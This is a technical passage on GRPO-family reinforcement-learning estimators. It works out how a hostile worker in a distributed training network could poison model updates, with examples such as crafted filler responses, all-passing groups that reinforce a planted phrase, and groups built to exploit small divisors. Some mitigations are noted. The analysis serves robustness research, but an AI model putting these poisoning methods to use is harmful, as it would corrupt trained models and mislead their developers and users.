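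A worker who selects genuine samples only by whether they pass can change the size of the expected update but not its direction. The selected correct responses still have an average score vector of $\nabla p/p$ and the wrong ones $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, so the expected update on that prompt remains a positive multiple of $\nabla p$ under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. To change the direction, the worker has to select by another property, such as length, or craft the responses.

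A horizontal attack also declines under Dr. GRPO much as it does under GRPO. In the group of 12 with three poisoned responses that pass, each poisoned response's advantage falls from 0.75 to 0.25 when six of the nine honest responses pass instead of none. Under GRPO it falls from 1.73 to 0.58, which is also a drop of two thirds. With graded rewards, a response's advantage can still change sign, because the change comes from mean-centering, which Dr. GRPO keeps.

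### Honest responses in a shared group

In a horizontal network, honest responses share a group with responses from other workers, here called fillers. A filler changes the group mean and therefore the advantage of every honest response, but this does not bias what the model learns from those responses.

To see why, take one honest response in a pass/fail group and hold the other seven fixed. Let $A(1)$ be the advantage it would get if it passed and $A(0)$ the advantage if it failed. The model samples the response from its own distribution, so the expected contribution is

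$$A(1)\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,s(y) \;+\; A(0)\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,s(y) \;=\; \big[A(1) - A(0)\big]\,\nabla p$$

If $m$ of the seven filler responses pass, mean-centering alone gives the honest response an advantage of $A(1) = (7-m)/8$ when it is correct and $A(0) = -m/8$ when it is wrong. Each additional filler that passes lowers both advantages by 1/8, so the difference between them is always 7/8.

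| Other responses that pass | Dr. GRPO, $A(1)$ and $A(0)$ | Difference | GRPO, $A(1)$ and $A(0)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 and 0 | 0.875 | 2.65 and 0 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 0.750 and −0.125 | 0.875 | 1.73 and −0.38 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.500 and −0.375 | 0.875 | 1.00 and −0.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0.250 and −0.625 | 0.875 | 0.58 and −1.29 | 1.87 |
| 7 | 0 and −0.875 | 0.875 | 0 and −2.65 | 2.65 |

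Dividing by the standard deviation lets the fillers change the size of the honest response's expected contribution by a factor of up to 1.5. The direction stays the same because the difference is always positive.

The result for mean-centering also holds for graded rewards, because mean-centered rewards are leave-one-out advantages scaled by $(G-1)/G$, and the leave-one-out baseline doesn't depend on the response. Bereket and Leskovec obtain the same factor for groups in which the model generates every response. When advantages are divided by the standard deviation, the limit of 1.5 no longer holds for graded rewards. In the earlier example of a judge scoring from 0 to 1, replacing one response with one that scored 0 raised the standard deviation from 0.094 to 0.235. This cuts the contribution of the seven honest responses to about 40% of its former size under GRPO, but not under Dr. GRPO.

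Fillers usually make the honest gradient noisier. If all score vectors have about the same length, the noise grows with the average of $(r_i - b)^2$, which equals $p(1-p) + (b-p)^2$ for a fixed baseline $b$. Suppose the model solves a problem one time in four, and four of the eight responses are fillers. With an accurate baseline of 0.25, the average is 0.19. It nearly doubles to 0.37 if all four fillers pass, because the baseline rises to about 0.68, but it reaches only 0.21 if they all fail. Fillers can also reduce the noise when correct responses have much longer score vectors than wrong ones. In Bay and Yearick's one-parameter prompts, the least noisy baseline at this success rate is 0.75, so fillers that pass would reduce the noise. In either case, the four honest responses contribute only half as much as eight would, because they fill half the slots.

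The argument holds only if the fillers don't depend on the honest responses and the trainer keeps every group. Discarding unanimous groups violates the second condition, and according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the resulting bias. The argument also fails with a diversity bonus, because an honest response's own reward then depends on the fillers.

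The protection disappears if a worker sees the honest responses before choosing the fillers. Suppose there is one honest response and the worker fills the other seven slots. If the worker always chooses fillers with the same reward as the honest response, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the honest response. If the worker instead chooses failing fillers when it passes and passing fillers when it fails, the advantages are $A(1) = 0.875$ and $A(0) = -0.875$, which doubles the honest response's usual influence.

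The worker can also bias training by supplying seven passing fillers only when the honest response solves the problem with a certain method. Correct answers that use the method get an advantage of zero, while other correct answers can get 0.875. The model then learns to prefer other methods, even though the honest worker sampled fairly and the checker made no mistakes.

Crafted fillers do not bias the honest responses' contribution to the gradient, but they add their own. For an honest response, the advantages for passing and failing balance because the model produces both kinds of response with its own probabilities. A crafted correct response always passes, so no failures balance its successes. It contributes its full advantage times its score vector, and under Dr. GRPO that advantage still ranges from 0 to 0.875, depending on the rest of the group.

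## DAPO discards unanimous groups and HA-DW corrects the resulting bias

Removing the division by the standard deviation does not help unanimous groups, whose advantages are zero either way. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in March 2025, discards these groups and samples replacements. HA-DW (History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting), from 2026, adjusts the advantages in the groups that remain. Both methods are meant to improve training on honest samples, not to resist hostile workers.

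### Dynamic sampling

DAPO's filtering step is called dynamic sampling. It works as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and samples $G$ responses to each.
2. The checker marks the responses. The trainer discards every group that is all correct or all wrong and puts the rest in a buffer.
3. If the buffer doesn't yet hold enough groups for a full batch, the trainer draws more prompts and repeats the first two steps.
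4. Once the buffer is full, the trainer computes the advantages and updates the model.

The advantages still follow GRPO's formula, including the division by the standard deviation. *DAPO* (2025) justifies the filter on the grounds that more groups become all correct as a model improves, so fewer groups in each batch contribute to the gradient, which gets smaller and noisier.

In the paper's experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Four other training changes raised this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%, the largest gain from any one change. The researchers added the changes one after another, so the result doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would help on its own.

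*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no such gain with groups of eight. Dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not the model's accuracy. The paper suggests that the filter can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. That explanation doesn't fit DAPO's filter, which keeps or discards whole groups.

### How many groups the filter discards

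If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group is all correct with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The rate of unanimous groups is therefore

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The probability that a group of eight is unanimous is under 1% at a success rate of $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.1$ and 66% at $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick averaged this probability over the success rates in Big-Math. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures.

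| Group size | Unanimous groups | Groups sampled per group kept | Responses sampled per group kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 2.4 | 10 |
| 8 | 44% | 1.8 | 14 |
| 16 | 32% | 1.5 | 24 |
| 32 | 23% | 1.3 | 42 |
| 64 | 17% | 1.2 | 77 |

Larger groups discard fewer prompts but require more responses per prompt. They also can't eliminate unanimous groups on this data, because the model that produced the success rates failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%. To check the formula, Bay and Yearick drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts, and 43% were unanimous.

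Dynamic sampling requires more samples as training progresses. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run, the share of unanimous groups rose toward one as the model mastered its prompts, and dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many samples as training without it. *DAPO* reports that the extra sampling did not significantly lengthen training. When the trainer waits for every response before updating, the longest responses determine most of the generation time, and the model also needed fewer updates.

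*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed group size, the filter discards mostly very hard and very easy prompts, which steers training toward prompts of medium difficulty. It proposes adapting the sampling to each prompt. Bay and Yearick's calculations support using unequal group sizes. For GRPO's average update to reach 95% of its large-group value, a prompt that the model solves half the time needs 11 responses, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

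### The bias among the groups that remain

If the trainer averages over every group, the group mean equals $p$ on average, so it is an unbiased estimate of the success rate. Among the groups that survive the filter, it is biased. For $p = 0.1$ and groups of eight:

1. All eight responses fail with probability $0.9^8 = 0.43$. The chance that all eight pass is one in a hundred million.
2. The filter therefore keeps 57% of the groups.
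3. The discarded groups have a mean of 0, so the kept groups account for the whole average of 0.10. Their own mean must be $0.10/0.57 \approx 0.18$.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* gives the general formula, in which $\hat{p}$ is the group mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p} \mid \text{kept}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - (1-p)^G - p^G}$$

This is greater than $p$ when $p < 1/2$, less than $p$ when $p > 1/2$, and equal to $p$ when $p = 1/2$. If $p < 1/G$, the mean of every kept group exceeds $p$, because each kept group has at least one correct response and therefore a mean of at least $1/G$.

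The paper calls $r - p$ the true advantage of a response with reward $r$. On hard prompts, a group mean that is too high makes the computed advantage too low. An early version from January 2026 described GRPO's advantages as inherently biased. The revised version limits the claim to kept groups and shows that the bias averages to zero over all groups.

For correct answers to hard prompts, the paper proves that the average advantage in kept groups is below the true value whenever $p$ is less than one half. This is also the case after dividing by the standard deviation. Its formulas give these values for $p = 0.1$ and groups of eight:

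| | True value | Average over all groups | Average over kept groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response, mean-centered | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Wrong response, mean-centered | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Correct response, divided by standard deviation | 3.00 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Wrong response, divided by standard deviation | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.45 |

The filter hardly affects correct responses, because a group that contains one can't be all wrong. With mean-centering alone, their average advantage falls short of 0.90 by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$. With division by the standard deviation as well, it falls short of 3.00, largely because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. The filter does change the average advantage of wrong responses, because it removes those whose advantage was zero.

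The bias also leaves the expected direction of training unchanged under DAPO's procedure. A unanimous group contributes nothing to the update whether or not the trainer discards it, so the average update over kept groups is the average over all groups divided by the share that the filter keeps. That share is a single number for the whole dataset, so every prompt keeps its relative weight, apart from effects of averaging over tokens. For a prompt with $p = 0.1$, a kept group gives on average 1.76 times the update of all the prompt's groups, but only 57% of them survive the filter, so the two factors cancel. GRPO without the filter therefore already has the preference for middling prompts that *Reinforce-Ada* describes.

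The weights do change if the trainer keeps resampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group. A prompt the model solves 5% of the time then gets three times its usual weight, while one it solves half the time gets almost no increase.

### How HA-DW reweights the advantages

HA-DW compares each group's success rate with a running estimate of how well the model does overall, called the difficulty anchor and written $C$.

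1. The trainer computes the batch accuracy $b$, the share of correct responses in the whole batch.
2. It updates the anchor to $(1-\eta_t)\,C + \eta_t\, b$, and the next batch uses the result.
3. A history buffer holds the anchor's recent values. The step size $\eta_t$ is proportional to their standard deviation, so the anchor moves faster when the model's accuracy is changing and slower when it is stable.
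4. For each group, the trainer subtracts the anchor from the group's own mean reward. A negative difference marks the prompt as harder than usual.
5. It multiplies each advantage by $\lambda\, e^{\pm|\hat{p} - C|}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. The exponent is positive for correct responses to hard prompts and for wrong responses to easy ones, and negative for the rest.

The paper also describes a simpler anchor, an average over a fixed number of recent batches.

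The rule in step 5 simplifies to giving every group's correct responses the factor $\lambda\, e^{C - \hat{p}}$ and its wrong responses the factor $\lambda\, e^{\hat{p} - C}$.

With an anchor of 0.5 and $\lambda = 1$, HA-DW raises the average mean-centered advantage of a correct response in a kept group from 0.79 to 1.07 for the prompt with $p = 0.1$, overshooting the true value of 0.90. It moves the average for a wrong response from −0.17 to −0.12, close to the true −0.10. The ratio of their magnitudes rises from 4.7 to 8.6, close to the true ratio of 9. The paper proves that a suitable $\lambda$ brings an advantage closer to its true value, but the suitable range varies by prompt, and the method uses one $\lambda$ for all of them.

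HA-DW also changes the weight of the prompt. In this example, it increases the expected update by 29%. By symmetry, the increase is the same for a prompt with $p = 0.9$, where the factor strengthens the penalty on rare wrong answers. Since the filter had not changed the relative weights of prompts, HA-DW adds a preference here for very hard and very easy prompts.

### What HA-DW gained

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* tested HA-DW with groups of eight and reports the average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

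| Average accuracy (%) | Without HA-DW | With HA-DW |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 46.8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 49.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 50.7 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 25.7 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO | 26.5 | 28.1 |

Over five runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, gains ranged from 1.4 to 3.2 points across the benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on the hardest levels and stayed about the same on the easier ones. Part of the overall gain came from longer responses. When both methods had the same budget of generated tokens, the lead shrank from 2.2 points to 1.5.

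The reweighting contributes more of the gain than the history buffer. Average accuracy was 46.5% with GRPO, between 47.8% and 48.1% with a constant anchor of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and 48.7% with the moving anchor. Accuracy also depended on $\lambda$, rising from 47.4% at $\lambda = 1$ to 48.7% at $\lambda = 1.3$.

The results fit the claim that reweighting helps, but they don't show that it helps by removing a bias caused by the filter. The training settings list "filtering" as off for every method, including DAPO. If that setting refers to dynamic sampling, the DAPO runs kept their unanimous groups.

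### A worker against the filter

A worker who fills a whole group can always keep the filter from discarding it by including at least one correct and one wrong response. In a unanimous group, changing one response is enough. Dynamic sampling doesn't change the advantages in a mixed group.

The filter does raise the worker's share of the batch. Suppose workers submit groups until the batch is full, and a hostile worker supplies a share $f$ of the submissions, all of them mixed. If a share $q$ of the honest groups is mixed, the hostile worker's share of the kept groups is

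$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,q}$$

If a hostile worker sends a quarter of the submissions and 56% of the honest groups are mixed, as in Big-Math, the worker's groups make up 37% of the filtered batch. Without the filter, they were already 37% of the groups that affect the model, because the honest unanimous groups had no effect. Replacing those unanimous groups with mixed ones makes the batch's total update about 1.5 times as large, and the hostile part grows by the same factor.

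A worker can also submit unanimous groups on purpose. The model learns nothing from them, but the trainer has to replace them. If a quarter of the submissions are deliberately unanimous, the trainer needs a third more submissions to fill a batch.

In a horizontal network, a single response can determine whether the trainer keeps a group. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, seven honest responses will all fail about 70% of the time. When they do, the worker in the eighth slot can submit another failure, and the trainer will discard the group and move on to a new prompt. If the worker instead submits a correct response, the trainer keeps the group and the response gets an advantage of 2.65. The worker can therefore influence which hard prompts the model trains on.

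The filter also changes the result about fillers when the average is taken only over kept groups. With mean-centering, an honest response contributes $0.875\,\nabla p$ on average, whatever the other seven responses are. If all seven fail, the filter keeps the group only when the honest response passes, so the average contribution per kept group becomes $0.875\,\nabla p/p$. At $p = 0.1$, that is ten times as large, but the filter keeps only one such group in ten, so the average over all submitted groups is still $0.875\,\nabla p$.

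### A worker against HA-DW

A worker can affect HA-DW through the anchor and through the group's own mean in step 4.

The anchor depends on the whole batch, which limits how far one worker can move it. Suppose the worker supplies a share $f$ of the responses with accuracy $w$, and the honest responses have accuracy $a$. The batch accuracy is

$$b = (1-f)\,a + f\,w$$

This differs by $f(w-a)$ from what it would be if the worker's responses had the same accuracy as the honest ones. If the worker keeps this up for $n$ batches while the honest accuracy stays constant, the shift in the anchor is

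$$\Delta C = f\,(w-a)\Big[1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\eta_t)\Big]$$

The bracketed term lies between 0 and 1, so the anchor shifts up by at most $f(1-a)$ or down by at most $f\,a$. If the worker supplies a quarter of the batch and the honest accuracy is 0.5, the anchor moves by at most 0.125 in either direction. An upward shift of this size multiplies the advantages of correct responses in every group by 1.13 and those of wrong responses by 0.88. Each batch uses the anchor from before its own update, so the worker affects only later batches.

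To cause the largest shift, the worker has to submit only correct or only wrong responses. In a vertical network, this makes all of its own groups unanimous, so they have no direct effect on the model. If the trainer discards those groups before computing the batch accuracy, they don't move the anchor either. With mixed groups of eight, the worker's accuracy can range only from 1/8 to 7/8, which limits the shift in this example to 0.094.

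A constant anchor would remove this influence. In the paper's tests, that cost between 0.6 and 0.9 points of accuracy.

The group's own mean gives the worker more influence. Here are the test groups with an anchor of 0.5 and $\lambda = 1$:

| Correct responses out of eight | Advantage of a correct response, GRPO | With HA-DW | Total push, GRPO | With HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 3.85 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
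| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Under GRPO, the worker can change a correct response's advantage by a factor of 7 by choosing the other seven responses in the group. HA-DW multiplies this factor by $e^{0.75}$, which raises it to 14.8. The anchor and $\lambda$ don't affect this result because they cancel in the ratio.

HA-DW also reduces the number of passing responses the worker needs. The total push becomes $\lambda\,\sigma\,e^{C-\hat{p}}$, which in a group of eight peaks at two correct responses instead of four. With the same anchor and $\lambda$, two correct responses give a total push of 0.56, and one gives 0.48, nearly as much as an even split under GRPO. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) would increase a worker's influence in the same way, since it amplifies the advantages of rare correct responses in the groups that dynamic sampling keeps.

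After HA-DW reweights a group, the group's advantages no longer sum to zero. Under GRPO, a phrase that appears in all eight responses gets no net push. In the test group with one correct response, HA-DW gives the same phrase a net upward push of 0.25. With an anchor of 0.5, a group with seven correct responses would push it down by the same amount. Someone can exploit this by crafting groups, but when the model samples the groups without manipulation, the expected update still points toward a higher success rate.

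The paper's noise test, which flipped the rewards of some hard prompts while training the 4-billion-parameter model, gives some evidence of how HA-DW handles corrupted groups. Average accuracy fell from 46.5% to 43.5% with GRPO and from 48.7% to 44.1% with HA-DW, so HA-DW's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6. The flips were random, but a worker could concentrate its responses on the hard prompts that HA-DW weights most.

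## Weights that depend less on group composition

HA-DW gives rare successes even more weight than GRPO does. Other methods instead limit how much the group, or one unusual score in it, can change an advantage. They are meant to handle lucky guesses, checker errors and outlying scores, which all occur without an attacker. Blagoev and colleagues built defenses against hostile workers, but those reject responses or set rewards to zero and leave GRPO's formula unchanged.

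Every accuracy gain reported for these methods comes from honest samples, in some cases with random errors added to the rewards, so their effect on a worker's influence has to be worked out from their formulas.

### SignBalance gives every correct response the same weight

Wang and colleagues designed SignBalance because GRPO rewards a lucky guess as strongly as a reasoned answer. Guessing is possible even in ordinary math training. In their set of 7,399 problems, 56% have answers such as small whole numbers or simple fractions, and a model that always answers "2" would be right 2.69% of the time. SignBalance replaces GRPO's advantages with

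$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = c, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -c\,\frac{k}{G-k}$$

where $c$ is a constant, set to 1 in the experiments. The ratio makes the advantages in a mixed group add up to zero.

| Correct responses out of eight | Advantage, correct: GRPO | SignBalance | Advantage, wrong: GRPO | SignBalance | Total push: GRPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1 | −0.38 | −0.14 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
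| 4 | 1.00 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 1 | −2.65 | −7.00 | 0.33 | 0.875 |

Having more failures in a group no longer increases a correct response's advantage. In a group of eight, each passing response contributes 0.125 to the total push, regardless of how the other seven score.

The advantage of a wrong response now depends more on group composition. It ranges from −0.14 to −7, a factor of 49, compared with a factor of seven under GRPO. If all eight responses are correct and the checker rejects one by mistake, that response gets −7 instead of the −2.65 it would get under GRPO.

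The total push is $ck/G$, so it keeps growing as the worker adds correct responses. If the model solves a problem one time in four, the average total push in honest groups is $0.25c$, and a group with seven correct responses out of eight gets 3.5 times that. If the model solves it one time in twenty, the ratio is 17.5. Under GRPO, the largest total push a worker can produce on these two prompts is 1.3 and 4.3 times the honest average.

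SignBalance also removes a natural limit on horizontal attacks. In the earlier group of 12 with three poisoned responses that pass, the poisoned responses' share of the push under GRPO falls from 0.43 to 0.14 as honest passes rise from zero to six. Under SignBalance it stays at 0.25, so the attack is weaker than under GRPO at first, but it doesn't weaken as the honest models improve.

When every response in a group is correct, the ratio $k/(G-k)$ divides by zero, but only wrong responses use it and there are none. The published pseudocode has no separate rule for this case, so all eight correct responses would get an advantage of 1, and the group would have a total push of 1 with no negative advantages to offset it. Under GRPO, the same group would not update the model. A worker could therefore get a planted phrase reinforced by submitting eight passing responses that all contain it, without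 adding any failures. A trainer can prevent this by setting the advantages of all-correct groups to zero. All-wrong groups already have advantages of zero because their ratio is zero.

Fillers also have more effect on honest responses than they do under GRPO. If $m$ of the other seven responses pass, an honest response gets 1 when it is correct and $-m/(8-m)$ when it is wrong. The difference between these values, $8/(8-m)$, sets the size of the response's expected contribution. It rises from 1 when all the fillers fail to 8 when they all pass. Under GRPO the difference varies by a factor of 1.5, and under mean-centering it is constant.

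Even without a worker, the method moves training toward easy prompts. For groups of eight sampled by the model, the expected update works out to

$$\frac{1-p^8}{1-p}\,\nabla p$$

The factor in front of $\nabla p$ is 1.05 for a prompt the model solves 5% of the time, 2.0 at 50% and 6.7 at 95%. GRPO's weights for these prompts are about 2.5, 1.9 and 2.5.

SignBalance's measured gains are modest. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on math with groups of 16. Its average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 36.6% with SignBalance, 36.3% with DAPO and 34.2% with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance beat GRPO by 1.0 point.

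The gains on the smaller model were largest on tests with few possible answers. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT-Math and from 29.5% to 35.4% on AQuA, a multiple-choice test. It fell from 56.6% to 53.6% on MATH-500. The SAT-Math percentages are consistent with a 64-question test, on which the gain would be four questions. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its average score on the same eight benchmarks, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate.

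Balancing the two sides matters for accuracy. A version that gave every response an advantage of +1 or −1 reached 35.1%, as did one with fixed advantages of 2.5 and −1.

### Noise-aware reweighting shrinks lopsided groups

Shen and colleagues start from the errors in the marks. They assume that each pass/fail mark is wrong with a fixed probability $\rho$, independently of the others, and ask how far to trust a group with $k$ passes. Their method, S-GRPO, works in two steps:

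1. It estimates the true share of correct responses as $t = (k/G - \rho)/(1-2\rho)$, and sets $t$ to 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range.
2. It multiplies every GRPO advantage in the group by

$$w = (1-2\rho)\,\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\frac{k}{G}\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)}}$$

This weight minimizes the expected squared difference between the reweighted advantages and the ones that error-free marks would give. Before reweighting, both sets of advantages have mean zero and variance one, so the expected squared difference is $w^2 - 2w\,\mathrm{Cov} + 1$, where Cov is the covariance between the two sets. It is smallest when $w = \mathrm{Cov}$. When $\rho = 0$, the weight is 1 and S-GRPO is the same as GRPO.

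| Correct responses out of eight | Advantage, correct: GRPO | $\rho = 0.10$ | $\rho = 0.15$ | Total push: GRPO | $\rho = 0.10$ | $\rho = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.11 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |

If the share of passes in a group is no higher than the assumed error rate $\rho$, all of them could be mistakes, so the group gets a weight of zero. The same applies to groups with equally few failures. With groups of 16 and $\rho = 0.20$, this removes every group with three or fewer passes and every group with 13 or more.

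A worker with one slot loses the most from this rule. At $\rho = 0.15$, a lone correct response in a group of eight gets no credit, so a horizontal attacker needs a second response to pass before the group counts. The worker can still decide whether a group counts when exactly one of the seven honest responses passes. A failure in the eighth slot then gives the group no weight, and a pass gives it 57% of its usual weight.

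S-GRPO gives an even split the highest weight because it treats balance as a sign that the marks are reliable, but a worker who fills the whole group can produce an even split on purpose. Honest groups also lose weight. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, 94% of honest groups of eight have no effect at $\rho = 0.15$, and an even split gets 24 times the average total push of an honest group, compared with 4.3 times under GRPO. If the model solves the problem one time in four, the ratio is 1.9, compared with 1.3 under GRPO.

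In ordinary training, S-GRPO beat GRPO on all three models tested, measured by average accuracy on four math benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 51.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

The Dr. GRPO scores for the two larger models come from the original Dr. GRPO paper, and the other trained scores are averages over each run's three best checkpoints. The best assumed error rate was 0.15 for the 1.5B model and 0.10 for the 7B model. S-GRPO also kept learning when 20% of rewards were flipped at random, while GRPO stalled. Random flips match the assumption behind the weights, but a model that exploits a known flaw in the checker produces errors that are neither random nor independent.

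### Correcting for measured error rates

The same concern about noisy marks can lead to the opposite treatment of a lone success. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measure how often a reward model passes wrong answers ($\rho^+$) and how often it rejects correct ones ($\rho^-$). They estimate both rates on a held-out fifth of the training data, in which they corrupt half of the correct answers. Then they replace each 0/1 reward $\tilde{r}$ with

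$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

On average $\hat{r}$ equals the true reward. GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, because the advantages stay the same when every reward is shifted by one constant and divided by another. The researchers therefore also change the divisor. They compute the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part that checker errors would add, and divide by the square root of what remains.

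Suppose both error rates are 0.10. In the test group with one correct response:

1. The corrected rewards are 1.125 for the pass and −0.125 for each failure, so the pass lies 1.094 above the mean.
2. Their sample variance is 0.195, and checker errors account for 0.141 of it.
3. The remaining variance is 0.055, which gives a divisor of 0.234.
4. The advantage of the correct response is 1.094/0.234 = 4.68.

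For the only correct response in a group of eight, GRPO with the sample standard deviation gives an advantage of 2.47, and S-GRPO gives 1.11 when it assumes the same error rate as noise-corrected GRPO. S-GRPO shrinks the group's advantages because the correctness labels may be wrong. Noise-corrected GRPO instead attributes part of the group's spread to labeling errors and divides by the smaller remainder. It gives each correct response 1.13 in the group with four correct responses and 0.67 in the group with seven. Its total push is 0.58, 0.57 and 0.58 in the groups with one, four and seven correct responses, so a lopsided group counts slightly more than an evenly split one.

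The divisor can also become very small. If both error rates are 0.15, the remaining variance for the group with one correct response is slightly negative, and the algorithm replaces it with a small positive constant. A constant of $10^{-4}$ would give the correct response an advantage of 125. Most trainers cap the size of the whole update, but this group would still dominate its batch. S-GRPO sets the same group's advantages to zero at this error rate. A worker who knows the error rates could create such a group deliberately, so a trainer would need a much larger minimum divisor.

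The version for Dr. GRPO avoids the problem because it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Mean-centering removes the subtracted $\rho^+$, leaving every advantage multiplied by $1/(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)$. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of rates for the whole dataset, so the correction multiplies all advantages by the same number and has no effect on group composition. It strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, much as lowering that penalty's weight would.

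This may explain the largest gain the researchers measured with a real reward model rather than artificial noise. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that passes 2% of wrong answers and rejects 39% of correct ones, has a multiplier of 1.70. Under Dr. GRPO, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.5% to 59.2%.

The gains for GRPO itself are harder to interpret. A 0.6-billion-parameter model went from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another. The researchers also ran a version that corrects the rewards but keeps the ordinary standard deviation, which by their own argument gives the same advantages as plain GRPO. It scored 72.8% with the first reward model, 3.7 points below plain GRPO, and 73.1% with the second, slightly above plain GRPO. Differences between runs with identical advantages can therefore be as large as the reported gains.

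The correction requires $\rho^+ + \rho^-$ to be less than 1, so that a correct answer is more likely to pass than a wrong one. In the simplified model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), checker errors slow learning as long as the sum is below 1. At exactly 1 the language model learns nothing, and above 1 it learns to give wrong answers. The paper's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, with artificial noise in the rewards, showed the same reversal.

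They also predict that training with a noisy but useful checker eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect one. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training with the noisy checker ends up worse. The two results are compatible because only the second includes the drift penalty, which has a stronger effect when the reward signal is weaker. Both analyses treat the error rates as properties of the checker, but the rates also depend on the responses being checked. If a worker submits only wrong answers that pass, the false-pass rate on its responses is 1, even if the calibration data gave a much lower rate.

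### RoVR limits the effect of an extreme score

With graded rewards, one extreme score can shift the group mean and enlarge the standard deviation until the other responses have nearly equal advantages. Li and colleagues' RoVR estimator handles the shifted mean and the enlarged standard deviation separately.

It first replaces the mean with a robust center. RoVR divides the group's rewards into blocks, and in each block it finds the value $u$ that minimizes the sum of

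$$\sqrt{1 + \Big(\frac{R_i - u}{c}\Big)^2}$$

Rewards within about $c$ of a block's center influence it much as they would a mean, while more distant rewards influence it only as much as they would a median. RoVR then takes the median of the block centers and adds a small correction to reduce noise.

The other step bounds each response's deviation $d_i$ from that center at a maximum of $\kappa$, and computes the scale from the bounded deviations:

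$$\chi_i = \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{1 + (d_i/\kappa)^2}}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{\chi_i}{\sqrt{s_{\min}^2 + \frac{1}{G}\sum_j \chi_j^2}}$$

The constant $s_{\min}$, 0.001 in the experiments, prevents division by zero.

Li and colleagues tested both steps on the 5,000 saved groups of 16 described earlier, using $c = \kappa = 1$. These are the results of shifting one score by 16 standard deviations:

| | Shift of the center, in standard deviations | Growth of the divisor | Contrast kept among the other responses |
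|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 27.4 times | 3.6% |
| Robust center only | 0.06 | 28.2 times | 3.5% |
| Robust center and bounded deviations | 0.06 | 1.9 times | 52% |

The robust center alone hardly changes the contrast. It stays near the honest rewards, but the extreme response is still far from it and enlarges the divisor for every response. Li and colleagues prove more generally that with a robust center and one shared divisor, either the extreme response's advantage grows without bound or the other advantages shrink to zero. Bounding the deviations avoids both outcomes.

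The published settings suit reward models with a wide range of scores. They have little effect with a judge that scores from 0 to 1, because no deviation can be much larger than $\kappa$. In the earlier group of eight judge scores between 0.50 and 0.80, replacing one response with one that scores 0 shrinks the gap in advantage between the best and worst unchanged responses to 40% of its original size under GRPO, and to 44% under RoVR with one block and $c = \kappa = 1$. Lowering both constants to 0.1 would raise the RoVR figure to 85%, but it would also flatten real differences larger than about 0.1.

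### Why a robust center needs an honest majority

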